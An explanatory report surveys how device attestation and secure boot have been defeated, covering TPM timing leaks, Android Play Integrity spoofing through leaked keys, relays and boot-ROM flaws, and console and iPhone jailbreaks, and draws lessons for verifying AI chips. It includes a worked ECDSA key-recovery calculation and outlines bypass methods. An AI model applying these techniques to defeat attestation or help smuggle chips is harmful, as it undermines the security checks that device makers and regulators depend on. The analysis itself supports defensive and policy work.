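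The attack on Intel's TPM needed 78 signatures in which k began with at least four zero bits. That happens once in 16 signatures, so about 1,250 were enough, and collecting them took less than four minutes. Recovering a key over a local network, from a server that used the TPM to authenticate itself, took a little over five hours. The attack on the STMicroelectronics chip took 40,000 signatures and 80 minutes. The command that produces quotes on Intel's TPM leaked in the same way, so answering verifiers could be enough to expose a TPM's attestation key. Intel released a fix nine months after hearing about the problem, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version of its chip.

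### How the attacks compare

| Attack | Work for each further device | Repair on devices already sold | What a verifier could notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening the chip (2010) | Microscope time at $350 an hour, plus any ruined chips | None known | Nothing in the signature |
| ROCA (2017) | $20,000 to $40,000 of computing for a 2048-bit key | Update, then new keys | That the key is weak, but not that someone has computed it |
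| Reset through sleep (2018) | Almost none | Firmware update from each PC maker | Nothing in the registers |
| Timing (2019) | Minutes to hours of collecting signatures | Update for Intel | Nothing in the signature |
| Glitching AMD's processor (2023) | Two to three hours | None | Nothing in the signature |
| Reset by cable (2025) | Under ten minutes | None known | Nothing in the registers |
| Restoring old data (2026) | Fitting a small board, or only rewriting the flash chip | No maker has promised one | Nothing, if it trusts the stored count |

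The reset through sleep and the timing flaw were class breaks, since the same software worked on every vulnerable machine. ROCA was unusual because the affected chips all shared a flaw, but computing each key cost a substantial sum. Both ROCA and the reset through sleep became public about five years after the faulty software or specification appeared, and someone may have known about them earlier.

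Most of the studies tested between two and nine machines, and nobody seems to have counted how often thieves or owners use any of these attacks.

### What certification missed

Two of these flaws were in products that had passed formal security tests. Common Criteria is an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate a product against a written list of threats. Its levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thorough the evaluation was, not how strong the product is. FIPS 140-2 is a US government standard for cryptographic hardware.

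Devices with the ROCA flaw held FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ certificates. The STMicroelectronics chip held FIPS 140-2 and EAL4+ certificates, and the list of threats for its evaluation included timing attacks. The evaluation laboratories missed both flaws, which outside researchers found without design documents. The researchers found ROCA by studying the statistics of many keys, and the timing leak by measuring how long the chip took to answer. The leak was avoidable, since a rival chip from Nuvoton took the same time for every ECDSA signature. Moghimi and colleagues wanted continuous evaluation to replace the existing process, which they said had failed twice.

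Certification may still have some value. Separate TPMs are usually certified, and Tarnovsky needed nine months and an electron microscope to extract the keys from an Infineon chip, whereas extracting them from AMD's firmware TPMs took an afternoon. But a certificate for an AI chip would mainly show that a laboratory had tried the attacks on its list, so a regulator would still need the kind of open-ended hostile testing that CNAS recommended.

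## How Android phones prove their state, and how the proof is faked

Windows PCs mostly use their TPMs locally, but whenever an Android app requests proof of the phone's state, a remote server has to verify it. Fraudsters and owners of modified phones have spent years faking that proof. Android is therefore a better test than the PC of whether remote attestation works when the device's owner tries to defeat it.

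### From SafetyNet to key attestation

Google introduced SafetyNet in 2017 so that app companies could tell genuine, unmodified phones from others. Google's software on the phone looked for signs of tampering and sent the results to Google's servers, which returned a signed verdict for the app company to check. But an owner who roots a phone, taking full control of its operating system, can change what other software sees. Moreira and Oswald note in *Symbolic verification for device and application integrity remote attestation protocols on Android* that rooting the phone or repackaging the app usually defeats software checks. Some app companies made this easier by generating the nonce or checking Google's verdict on the phone itself, where the owner could interfere, according to earlier research cited in *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026).

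Android 7.0 added key attestation, which moved the evidence into hardware. Android 8.0 made it compulsory, according to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*. An app asks the phone to create a key pair, and the phone's secure hardware signs a certificate that describes the key and how the phone booted. The secure hardware is either a trusted execution environment in the main processor or, on some phones, a separate chip called StrongBox, which resists physical attack better.

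Google launched Play Integrity in February 2022 to replace SafetyNet, which it shut down in January 2025. Google still verifies the phone, and the app company decides what to do with the verdict. At first Play Integrity used hardware evidence on only some phones. Since May 2025 it has required such evidence for every verdict on phones with Android 13 or later, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. App companies can also skip Play Integrity and check the phone's certificate on their own servers.

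### What one certificate contains

Suppose a bank sends a nonce to its app, and the phone answers with a certificate for a newly made key. The table compares three Pixel phones, using the layout in the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*. One runs Google's software, one has an unlocked bootloader and a rooted operating system, and one runs GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android.

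| Field | Google's software | Rooted phone | GrapheneOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signer | Attestation key certified under Google's root | Same | Same |
| Challenge | The bank's nonce | Same | Same |
| Bootloader | Locked | Unlocked | Locked |
| Boot state | Verified | Unverified | Self-signed |
| Key that verified the operating system | Google's | None the bank can rely on | GrapheneOS's |

The bank first checks the signatures up to Google's root. The rooted phone passes this step because its secure hardware is genuine and its report is accurate. It fails at the next step, when the bank reads in the report that the bootloader is unlocked.

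The lock state and boot state come from Verified Boot, Android's form of secure boot. On many phones, the owner can unlock the bootloader and install an unsigned operating system, but the phone first erases the user's data. The start-up code passes the boot state to the secure hardware before Android runs, so a modified operating system can't change it later.

This largely avoids the problem verifiers have with PCs, where nobody can list the right hashes for every machine. The certificate identifies the key that verified the operating system, so the bank can accept any release signed with that key without needing a new hash after each update. Three other fields give the dates of the latest security patches for the operating system, the vendor's code and the boot software, so the bank can refuse a phone whose software is genuine but two years out of date.

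The certificate also identifies the app that asked for the key. The operating system fills in this field, so a rooted phone could enter anything. But if the secure hardware reports a locked bootloader and a verified boot, the bank has good reason to believe the entry (Le Guevel, 2026, *Bypassing Android Hardware Attestation from the Analyst's Chair*).

Servers can make mistakes when they check a certificate chain. A phone's owner can use the attested key to sign a further certificate containing a false description, so Google tells servers to trust only the description nearest the root. *Breaking Chains* (Black Hat, 2025) describes a flaw in Google's own open-source library for reading these chains.

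### Basic, device and strong verdicts

An app company that uses Play Integrity receives labels instead of the certificate. On Android 13 and later they mean the following:

- **Basic:** the check ran on a physical Android device that supports key attestation. The bootloader may be unlocked, so a rooted phone can pass.
- **Device:** the bootloader is locked, and the operating system is one that a certified manufacturer supplied.
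- **Strong:** the phone meets the device standard and has had security updates for all its software within the past year.

Google estimated that the May 2025 changes would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%, and basic and device verdicts by about 0.4% each. Strong verdicts had not previously required recent updates, so roughly one in seven had presumably gone to phones without them.

People have found four main ways to obtain a verdict that their phone doesn't deserve.

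### Posing as an older phone

A server must know what kind of phone it is checking before it can decide what evidence to require. The oldest phones have no hardware attestation, and Google used hardware evidence only partly on Android 12 and earlier, so a newer phone that reports itself as an old model may get a more lenient check. The server is wrong to rely on the phone's description of itself, because that description comes from software the owner controls.

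Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakness in phone manufacturers' own attestation systems. For compatibility, these systems often kept a software check alongside the hardware one, and an attacker could easily force an app to use the software check.

Google's stricter rules seem to have dealt with this on recent phones. SANS, a security-training company, tested several tools for disguising a phone's identity on a Pixel 8a running Android 16, and the device verdict blocked all of them. A rule that exempted AI chips already sold would need a similar defence, since an owner could try to pass off a new chip as an exempt one.

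### Signing with a leaked factory key

The system relies on only secure hardware being able to use an attestation key. Anyone who has a copy of the key can sign a certificate saying that a phone that doesn't exist has a locked bootloader and a verified boot, and can include whatever nonce the bank sent.

On older phones, that assumption depends on every manufacturer and supplier that handles the key. Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, explain that manufacturers had to install a Google-supplied key on each phone with Android 8.0 or later. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how some of these keys leaked. Many manufacturers stored the key in a file that only one phone's secure hardware could decrypt, so a copy was useless elsewhere. But the development tools could also load unencrypted keys for testing, and anyone who found an unencrypted file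 on a phone sold to the public could copy the key. Google forbids unencrypted keys on production phones, but automated tests can't reliably detect them, so enforcement depends partly on audits and manufacturers' own statements.

Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) describes a manufacturer that published the means to decrypt a key in one of its own firmware updates. An attacker could get this key from a download, without the nine months Tarnovsky needed to read a TPM's keys. Attackers have also extracted keys through flaws in trusted execution environments.

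A leaked key works much like a class break until Google revokes it.

### Relaying the request to another phone

An attacker can fake attestation without a stolen key by relaying the server's challenge to an unmodified phone. Le Guevel, writing for the security company Quarkslab, demonstrated this with a rooted phone, an unmodified phone and a test server. The server rejected the rooted phone's own certificate because the bootloader was unlocked. When the unmodified phone answered the challenge and the rooted phone presented the result, the server accepted it because it did not check that the phone in the certificate was the phone running the app.

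Le Guevel's server ignored the field that identifies the app. When Le Guevel tested a server that checked this field, the server rejected the certificate because the unmodified phone had answered through a different app. To get round the check, an attacker would have to make the genuine app on the unmodified phone answer a challenge the attacker chose. That would normally mean rooting the phone, which would spoil its boot state. Le Guevel also proposes asking the phone to keep signing messages with the attested key. This would force the attacker to keep the unmodified phone connected throughout the session, but would not stop the relay.

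Guardsquare describes relays that are harder to stop because the answering phone is modified too. That phone either holds a leaked key or has a flaw that lets it report a locked bootloader, so it can copy the requesting app's identity into its answer, and checking the app would not catch the relay. One such phone can answer for many others, and its operator never has to give customers the key, which makes the key harder for Google to find.

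Systems other than Google's can also be vulnerable to relay attacks. Moreira and Oswald found one when they mathematically modelled version 2 of Samsung's Knox attestation, and GPU attestations can have the same weakness.

### Exploiting the phone that signs

The last approach is to break or deceive the secure hardware. Le Guevel cites researchers who recovered keys from Qualcomm's trusted execution environment through a side channel, inferring them from how its computations affected the rest of the processor. Others broke the protection around keys in Samsung's design.

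An owner can fake the proof without extracting a key from the secure hardware. That hardware receives the boot state from the start-up code and relies on the code being sound. An owner who can exploit a flaw in the code can run a modified operating system while a genuine key signs a certificate that describes the phone as locked and verified. Guardsquare reports a public exploit that does this on several models with MediaTek processors. The exploit doesn't leak a key, so Google has no stolen key to look for.

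An exploit of this kind normally works only on models that share the flaw. But a single vulnerable phone can also answer attestation requests relayed from phones that don't have the flaw.

### Why one leaked key affects so many owners

If each phone had its own permanent attestation key, companies could use it to track the phone, as with a TPM's endorsement key. Android's compatibility definition, the list of requirements for manufacturers, therefore made them share each key among many phones. An older version, which the phone company Unplugged reproduces, gives "one way of meeting this requirement" as using one key for at least 100,000 units of a given product. A product that sold fewer units could use a single key for all of them, and one that sold three million could have 30 keys.

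Suppose one of those 30 keys leaks and 500 people use it to disguise rooted phones. If Google revokes the key, those 500 lose access, but so do up to 100,000 honest owners. If Google doesn't revoke it, anyone who obtains a copy can use it.

Under Google's policy, leaked keys are always eligible for revocation, but Google usually delays revoking them if the affected phones can securely receive new keys. It also considers how many phones a revocation would affect. If an app company checks certificates itself, its server will keep accepting a revoked key until it consults the revocation list.

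If AI chips shared keys in batches of 100,000, revoking one key could cut off a frontier developer's whole cluster. But the privacy that shared keys provide matters much less for data-centre chips than for phones. A regulator tracking each chip's location would want to tell chips apart, and manufacturers could give every chip its own key.

### How long a leaked key lasts

Google publishes the revocation list, but its documentation doesn't give the list's size or growth rate. A count of entries would also be hard to interpret, because one entry may affect a single phone or 100,000, and Google can remove entries once the certificates expire.

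Estimates of how long a leaked key survives vary with when the clock starts:

- Google says it typically revokes a key within several days of discovering the leak.
- A-SIT Plus passes on community reports that keys traded online often last from days to a couple of weeks after they become widely visible.
- Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that the company sees criminals using leaked keys two months earlier on average, presumably compared with their revocation.

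Licel sells early warning of leaked keys, so it benefits if customers think the gap is long, and it gives no sample or method. Its figure is still compatible with the others. Google can't revoke a key it hasn't found, and it finds some by searching social media and public websites. A key shared by thousands of hobbyists is cheap for each of them but attracts attention sooner than one that a small group of fraudsters keeps to itself.

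Revocation forces users to keep getting new keys instead of relying on one. They need 26 a year if each key lasts two weeks, or six if each lasts two months. Revocation would probably work less well against AI chip smugglers, who would have no reason to post an extracted key online.

A verifier can look for leaked keys itself. Guardsquare recommends checking whether a key issued to one manufacturer's phones turns up on another's, or whether its use suddenly rises. This catches careless attackers, though a rooted phone can also report a false model.

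### Remote Key Provisioning and the new root

Google's long-term answer is Remote Key Provisioning, which arrived with Android 12. The phone generates a private key, and the factory records only the matching public key. The phone later uses the private key to identify itself to Google's server, which issues short-lived certificates for the phone's attestation keys. The factory therefore never holds a signing key that it could leak, and Google can revoke one phone's key without affecting other phones. In a statement quoted by the security company Venafi, Google says it can also stop issuing certificates to phones running software known to be compromised, and that phones can recover after a compromise.

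Frequent replacement also reduces the need for phones to share keys, because a key that soon changes can't identify a phone for long. The Android Open Source Project's compatibility definition for Android 17 no longer mentions batches of 100,000 and requires only that manufacturers prevent attestation keys from being used as permanent identifiers.

The changeover has been slow. XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* reported the original plan, but Google's current documentation describes support as optional under Android 15. Only phones that launch with Android 16 or later must use remote provisioning exclusively. Phones are often used for years, so servers will continue to receive proofs that rely on factory keys for some time.

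In 2026 Google also introduced a new root key. It began signing certificates under the new root on 1 February and planned for all remotely provisioned phones to use only that root by 10 April. Phones with factory keys can't switch, so they still depend on the old root. Someone with a leaked factory key can't produce a certificate chain that leads to the new root. A bank could therefore shut out all leaked factory keys by rejecting the old root, but it would also shut out every honest customer with an older phone. Google advises servers to accept both roots.

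Leaked factory keys therefore still worked after the change. In August 2026 Licel reported that some were passing both Play Integrity and direct key attestation as genuine hardware. A-SIT Plus cautions that many older phones protect their keys properly, so a factory key cannot necessarily be copied.

Remote provisioning does less against relays. It stops those that depend on a leaked factory key, if the server no longer accepts such keys. Guardsquare expects relays from phones with exploitable start-up code to keep working, and says that the MediaTek exploit already works on several remotely provisioned models. A key extracted from one of these phones is useful only until its certificate expires, but an attacker who controls the phone can keep using it to produce signatures.

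### How many apps check

Most apps don't request attestation. For *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig downloaded 125,421 Android apps in April 2025 and searched their code for text that SafetyNet and Play Integrity leave there even after common kinds of obfuscation. The table is calculated from their counts. Popular apps are those with at least a million downloads, and banking apps are those with "bank" in their internal name.

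| Category | Apps | Neither system | SafetyNet only | Play Integrity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular | 69,312 | 86.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

Google had shut SafetyNet down three months before the researchers collected these apps. About three-quarters of the banking apps that used SafetyNet or Play Integrity still referred only to SafetyNet. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either never relied on it for anything essential or let users continue when the check fails. If they let users continue, the check could not have kept out an owner who could block its answer. Some of the apps may be abandoned. More than half of the government apps had gone over two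 and a half years without an update, and only nine had moved from SafetyNet to Play Integrity.

Even the Play Integrity column overstates how many apps use it deliberately. The researchers decompiled 7,334 apps that appeared to contain Play Integrity code. In 2,393 of them, the code came only from outside libraries, and in just 341 it came only from the app's own developer. The most common source was Google's library for signing users in. In many such cases, the check mainly protects the library provider's servers and benefits the app only if the app's own functions depend on those servers.

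The study can't show how many apps refuse service after a bad verdict, because it searched the apps' code without watching them run. It also covers only Google's two systems, but apps that check certificates themselves are rare too. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that apps requested an attestation certificate for 0.98% of the keys they created in Android's key store. A January 2021 scan of 112,886 apps found only five that used key attestation.

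If a bank's app doesn't require attestation, running it on a rooted phone doesn't defeat attestation. Experience with phones therefore doesn't show clearly how well attestation works when every service enforces it.

### Google's 80% figure

Google's main evidence that the checks work is a claim in its October 2025 blog post, *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average "compared to other apps". The post doesn't explain how Google measured this, which apps it counted or what qualifies as unauthorised.

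MacDonald and Herwig describe the figure as an 80% reduction, but Google compares two groups of apps and doesn't say what happened to any app after it adopted the checks. The groups probably differ in other ways. In the *AttestLens* data, 86% of the banking apps that called Play Integrity also looked for signs of rooting, compared with 52% of the others. Companies that put more effort into security may well have less abuse whether or not they use Play Integrity.

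Hardware attestation may account for only part of the difference. Play Integrity also checks whether the user got the app from Google Play, which the post describes under the heading "unauthorized access". That check could reduce piracy a good deal without verifying the phone's boot state.

A better test would be to turn on enforcement for a random half of an app's users and compare fraud or piracy between the two halves. Google already advises companies to collect verdicts before enforcing them and then to introduce enforcement gradually, so some companies could probably run this test.

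### Locking out GrapheneOS

A phone running GrapheneOS can have a locked bootloader and current security patches and still fail the device verdict, because its operating system doesn't come from a manufacturer that Google has certified. The GrapheneOS project complains that apps that require this verdict are "enforcing Google's business interests rather than security". It says its system is excluded only because it doesn't license Google's apps, and that Play Integrity still passes some poor-quality phones with broken attestation hardware.

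GrapheneOS wants apps to check the hardware certificate directly. It publishes the keys that verify its releases, so a bank could accept a phone with the boot state "self-signed" if the certificate contained one of those keys. The bank could still refuse a rooted phone, and would depend on Google only for the list of revoked keys. GrapheneOS also recommends pinning, in which a server stores a key from a particular phone and later checks that the same hardware is responding. An attacker could then not impersonate that phone with a key leaked from another one. Pinning could suit AI chips too, since a manufacturer could record each chip's key before sale.

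Attackers can bypass this kind of attestation without extracting keys from the hardware. Le Guevel's relay did so, and a flaw in a phone's start-up code can produce a false certificate without revealing a key. GrapheneOS therefore overstates the case when it describes key extraction as the only practical bypass.

Google's general answer is that Play Integrity is an optional service that doesn't block anyone, and that developers may use its verdicts as they like. Google also says it can't vouch for the security, privacy or compatibility of systems it hasn't certified. This is partly fair, since Google hasn't tested GrapheneOS and a bank is free to accept it. But a bank that relies only on Play Integrity's labels can't tell GrapheneOS from a rooted phone, because neither can get more than the basic verdict. A phone with its manufacturer's original software, however, can pass the device check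 even if it hasn't had a security update for two years.

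## Consoles and iPhones broken through one key or one flaw

An Android phone reports what it booted, and a server decides how to respond. Consoles and iPhones rely mainly on secure boot, so the device refuses software that its maker hasn't approved. Console makers have often sold hardware at a loss and earned the money back on games, which gives them a strong reason to block copied and unlicensed games. Many owners want to run such games, and hackers have found ways to run them on most of the major consoles.

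| Device | On sale from | Break became public | Assumption that failed | Devices affected | Maker's remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 | Nobody can read a bus this fast | All consoles made until then | New boot ROM in later consoles |
| Xbox 360 (hypervisor) | November 2005 | February 2007 | The hypervisor checks requests properly | Consoles on firmware from late 2006 | Update |
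| Xbox 360 (glitching) | November 2005 | 2011 | The processor always carries out the check | Consoles made before the hardware changed | Later hardware |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | Signatures reveal nothing about the key | All consoles that trusted the key | New keys in later firmware |
| iPhone 4S to X | October 2011 | September 2019 | The boot ROM handles USB data safely | All of them | Newer chips |
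| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | The boot ROM handles USB data safely | All consoles with the original chip | Revised chip |

### The first Xbox

Microsoft built the Xbox largely from ordinary PC parts. It wanted to use a standard Intel processor, so it put the 512-byte boot ROM in a support chip. The ROM's code and its secret key for decrypting the next program travelled unencrypted to the processor over a bus, a set of wires on the circuit board. Microsoft assumed the bus was too fast for anyone to read.

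*Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) describes how Huang, then a student at MIT, read the original Xbox's secret key from a bus inside the console. Opening the chip that stored the key would have required an electron microscope, and a commercial analyser for the bus cost more than $25,000. But the bus had only ten signals and easily reached wires. Huang soldered on a custom $33 adapter board and connected it to a programmable chip already on hand from thesis work, though a suitable chip would have cost only about $50.

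Every Xbox contained the same key, which could encrypt programs as well as decrypt them, so anyone who had it could write a bootloader that the console would accept. The console checked that four bytes near the end of the bootloader decrypted to the right value, but the cipher handled each byte separately, so changing the rest of the bootloader did not affect them.

Huang recommended checking a digital signature instead. The console would then need only a public key, so someone reading the bus could copy the software but couldn't sign a modified version. The code for this probably wouldn't have fitted in 512 bytes.

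Companies were soon selling modchips, small circuits that owners solder into a console to bypass its checks. Microsoft put a new boot ROM in later consoles, but its check relied on a cipher with a known weakness, and hackers defeated that too. Prado's *Breaking the console*, a history of console security, describes an easier route that appeared later. Several approved games, including *MechAssault*, had flaws that let a doctored saved game run code. Xbox games had full control of the machine, so one such flaw gave hackers the same control.

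### The Xbox 360

The Xbox 360 checked signatures and ran its games under a hypervisor, a small program that controls what other software may do. An update in late 2006 introduced a bug in the hypervisor. Games requested services from it by number, and it was supposed to reject any number outside the permitted range. But it checked only the lower half of the number and then used the whole number to find the code to run, so an attacker could use the upper half to make it run other code. Microsoft fixed the bug in January 2007, seven weeks before the details became public.

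Hackers later found a way to bring the bug back. According to Prado, they rewrote the console's flash memory with an old bootloader and the vulnerable old software, then used a debugging connection that Microsoft had left active during part of the start-up. This worked because the console had weak protection against old firmware and because Microsoft chose to trust a management chip's firmware without verifying it. Microsoft blocked this method with another update.

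In 2011 two hackers, GliGli and Tiros, published an attack that needed no software bug. A modchip slowed the console's processor and sent a very short pulse to its reset line as the bootloader compared the hash of the next program with the expected one. If the timing was right, the processor skipped the comparison and started a modified program. The parts were cheap, and Microsoft could fix the problem only in new hardware. But each owner had to open the console and solder in a chip, or pay someone to do it.

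### The PlayStation 3 signing key

Sony signed its PlayStation 3 software with ECDSA, the signature method whose timing leaked keys from TPMs. ECDSA requires a new secret number for each signature, but Sony used the same one every time. A group called fail0verflow revealed this at a conference in December 2010, four years after the console went on sale.

Let z1 and z2 be the hashes of two programs that Sony signed. The private key d and the public number n are as in the TPM attack. Each signature contains r as well as s, and since r depends only on k, it was the same in both, which made the mistake easy to spot. The s values were:

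- s1 = (z1 + r·d)/k mod n
- s2 = (z2 + r·d)/k mod n

Subtracting one from the other removes the private key:

s1 − s2 = (z1 − z2)/k mod n

Everything here except k is public, so anyone can rearrange the equation to find k, and then use the first signature to find d:

- k = (z1 − z2)/(s1 − s2) mod n
- d = (s1·k − z1)/r mod n

In a small example, n = 23 and r = 9. The first program has z1 = 4 and s1 = 18, and the second has z2 = 10 and s2 = 10. Then k = (4 − 10)/(18 − 10) = −6/8. Modulo 23, −6 is the same as 17, and dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 8 × 3 = 24, which is 1 modulo 23. So k is 17 × 3 = 51, which is 5 modulo 23.

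The private key is d = (18 × 5 − 4)/9 = 86/9. Modulo 23, 86 is the same as 17, and dividing by 9 is the same as multiplying by 18. So d = 17 × 18 = 306, which is 7 modulo 23.

With k = 5 and d = 7, an attacker can sign any program. If its hash is 12, the signature has r = 9 and s = (12 + 9 × 7)/5 = 15, and a console would accept it as Sony's. On a real console, n has dozens of digits, so an attacker can't guess the key but can still calculate it from two signatures in the same few steps.

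George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the iPhone, then published a private signing key. A mistake in how Sony produced its signatures had exposed the key, so stronger hardware in the console wouldn't have prevented it. Prado notes that Sony couldn't easily revoke the key, because the console's root of trust depended on it. Rejecting everything signed with the key would also have blocked games that people had already bought. Later firmware used new keys and kept a list of older programs to accept. An AI chip that checks signed operating licences would have the same weakness.

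### iPhone boot ROMs

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips. A recovery mode lets a computer restore an iPhone's damaged software over USB, so the boot ROM has to process data from the computer before it has a signature to check. The boot ROM's code kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, which let the computer take control.

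Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, in an advisory for the CERT Coordination Center, say that only replacing the device guarantees protection from the exploit. They also note that an attacker needs physical access to the phone, that restarting it removes the changes, and that information protected by the Secure Enclave can't be accessed without the owner's PIN or fingerprint. These limits help against a thief, but an owner who wants to run unapproved software already has the phone and the PIN, and can repeat the exploit after every restart.

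Apple's next chip, the A12, had been on sale for a year by then and was immune to checkm8. But in June 2026, the security company Paradigm Shift published a different exploit, usbliter8, for the A12 and A13. It combines a fault in a USB controller designed by Synopsys with a mistake in Apple's boot ROM (Mascellino, 2026, *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*). The controller could store incoming data in the wrong place and overwrite memory that the boot ROM was using. Apple's chips have hardware that should confine such writes, but the boot ROM had configured it wrongly.

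The A13 also protects the addresses that a program returns to after finishing a task, which made the exploit harder to write but didn't stop it. The A14 and later chips appear to be configured correctly. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) recommends newer hardware as the most effective protection.

Together, the checkm8 and usbliter8 exploits cover nine generations of iPhone chip. Each became public about eight years after the first affected chip went on sale, although someone may have used either flaw privately before then. Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* says that checkm8 supported years of jailbreaking and forensic work on phones, and that usbliter8 can start an unsigned boot program, which secure boot is meant to prevent.

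This undermines CNAS's use of the iPhone as an example of hardware that blocks unauthorised software, at least for older models. It does less to undermine CNAS's praise of the Secure Enclave, because Paradigm Shift didn't break the Enclave, though it warned that control of the boot ROM could open new ways to attack it.

### The Nintendo Switch

The Switch is the closest of these devices to an AI chip in one respect, because Nvidia designed its processor, the Tegra X1. The processor's boot ROM had a recovery mode that accepted data over USB. In 2018 Kate Temkin and a group called ReSwitched disclosed that the mode would accept more data than its buffer could hold. The excess overwrote the address of the code the processor would run next, so the attacker gained control before any signature check. An owner needed only a piece of wire and a USB connection to a computer or a small dongle.

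Nintendo couldn't fix the flaw in consoles it had already sold, so it changed the chip in later ones. Walker (2026) writes in *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One* that tens of millions of people could have used the flaw.

### Why one break reached so many devices

A manufacturer gives every console of a model the same public key for checking software so that they can all run the same games. One private key can therefore sign software for all of them. If that key leaks, breaking each additional console takes about as much work as installing an ordinary program. Unlike a server checking Android phones, a console that checks software offline receives a revocation only through an update, which its owner can refuse.

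A boot ROM flaw also affects every chip, because the factory puts identical code in each one. An attacker who exploits it takes control before the device runs any software that Sony, Apple or Nintendo can update.

Giving each device its own key would limit the harm from extracting a device's secret, as Huang did. It wouldn't prevent breaks like those of the PlayStation 3, whose signing key belonged to Sony, or the Switch, whose attackers needed no key.

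A flaw that no update can fix isn't always a class break. Glitching the Xbox 360 exploited a weakness that millions of consoles shared and Microsoft couldn't repair, but the attack still took physical work on each console.

### Fuses, new chips and online bans

Fixing a bug isn't enough if owners can reinstall the version that had it, as the old Xbox 360 software shows. Chip makers can prevent this with fuses, tiny links that a chip can blow but that nobody is meant to be able to restore. Suppose version 8 of a console's firmware blows an eighth fuse. If the owner then reinstalls version 7, it won't start, because eight fuses are blown instead of seven. Restoring an old copy of the flash memory, which worked against AMD's TPMs, doesn't help because the fuses are in the chip.

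Both the Xbox 360 and the Switch have such fuses. They can protect a fix only if the manufacturer still controls the software that checks them. On the original Switch, the boot ROM flaw let attackers take over before the check and skip it.

New chips protect only people who buy a new device, and Nintendo's didn't end the attacks. In 2020 a group called Team Xecuter began selling modchips that glitched the revised Switch. Attackers had to install a modchip inside each console, often with delicate soldering, whereas the original flaw was a class break that worked on every Switch with the old chip and needed only a wire and a cable.

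Manufacturers can also respond by banning people from online services. Prado says that people who jailbreak a PlayStation 4 lose access to the PlayStation Network, which matters more to those who value online play than being able to run unsigned software. A ban doesn't restore secure boot and has little effect on someone who doesn't play online. Walker says little stopped owners of the original Switch from using the flaw if they stayed off Nintendo's online services.

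Even so, Walker says that "vanishingly few" of them used it, but gives no count. Nintendo sold 157 million Switches and 1.6 billion games for them, about ten per console. It sold just under a billion games for 154 million units of the earlier Nintendo DS, about six and a half per console. Piracy on the DS required only a special cartridge. The difference may have little to do with piracy, since the games, prices and ways of buying them had all changed. But the flaw clearly didn't ruin the Switch's business. A few thousand pirates hardly affect Nintendo's sales, so it could tolerate a level of evasion that might be unacceptable for AI chips, where a few thousand diverted chips could matter a great deal.

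### What the law adds

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and separately bans selling or distributing tools for doing so. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on circumvention every three years. Exemptions have allowed owners to jailbreak phones since 2010, but for consoles they cover little more than repairing a disc drive.

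In the United States, bypassing a console's protection may be illegal even if copying a game you own is not. GamesRadar+'s *The era of Switch 2 piracy is here* oversimplifies the law there when it says that, strictly speaking, it isn't illegal to back up games you own with a new tool for jailbroken consoles.

Prosecutors have mainly pursued the people who sell the tools. In February 2022 a US court sentenced Gary Bowser, who helped promote and sell Team Xecuter's products, to 40 months in prison. He had also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and $10 million to settle a separate civil case.

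Court cases like this can disrupt the supply of modchips, since somebody has to make and ship them, but they do less to stop the spread of information that is already public. Sony sued Hotz over the PlayStation 3 and later settled, but copies of the signing key kept circulating. A US court would also have little power over a company in China that had tampered with smuggled AI chips.

### The PlayStation 5 in 2026

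The PlayStation 5 went on sale in November 2020, and Sony has since shipped more than 100 million. Its security resisted widespread piracy for longer than the first Xbox's did, but at the end of September 2026 hackers released a jailbreak called Relapse. According to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version*, it worked on almost all firmware, but not on version 14.00, which was about two weeks old. Most consoles in shops still had vulnerable firmware. The jailbreak took less than a minute and could apparently run pirated copies of *Marvel's Wolverine*, a game released that month.

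Sony responded with version 14.10 in early October. *Jailbreak-PS5 verliert offenbar den PSN-Zugang, was geht noch?* (SecurityDog, 2026) reports that a console on 14.00 could no longer sign in to the PlayStation Network without the update, although Sony hadn't confirmed this. It also says that Relapse worked on 14.00 itself, contradicting TechSpot. Owners who kept the jailbreak would have to stay offline, and some games might not start if the console couldn't check their licences.

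On 20 October, *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) described a video of an apparent exploit on the newest firmware. Sony released another update the next day and three more by 3 December. It told players they needed the 18 November update for *Grand Theft Auto 6*. According to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026), the current jailbreaks reportedly work only on older firmware. But a hacker who had received $50,000 from Sony for reporting a flaw in September was advising people who wanted a jailbreak not to update past the November version.

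Sony can't force an owner to install an update, but it can make new games require it. This works well when the people avoiding updates want something new every few months. It was less effective against Relapse, presumably because the exploit ran on firmware almost as recent as the games.

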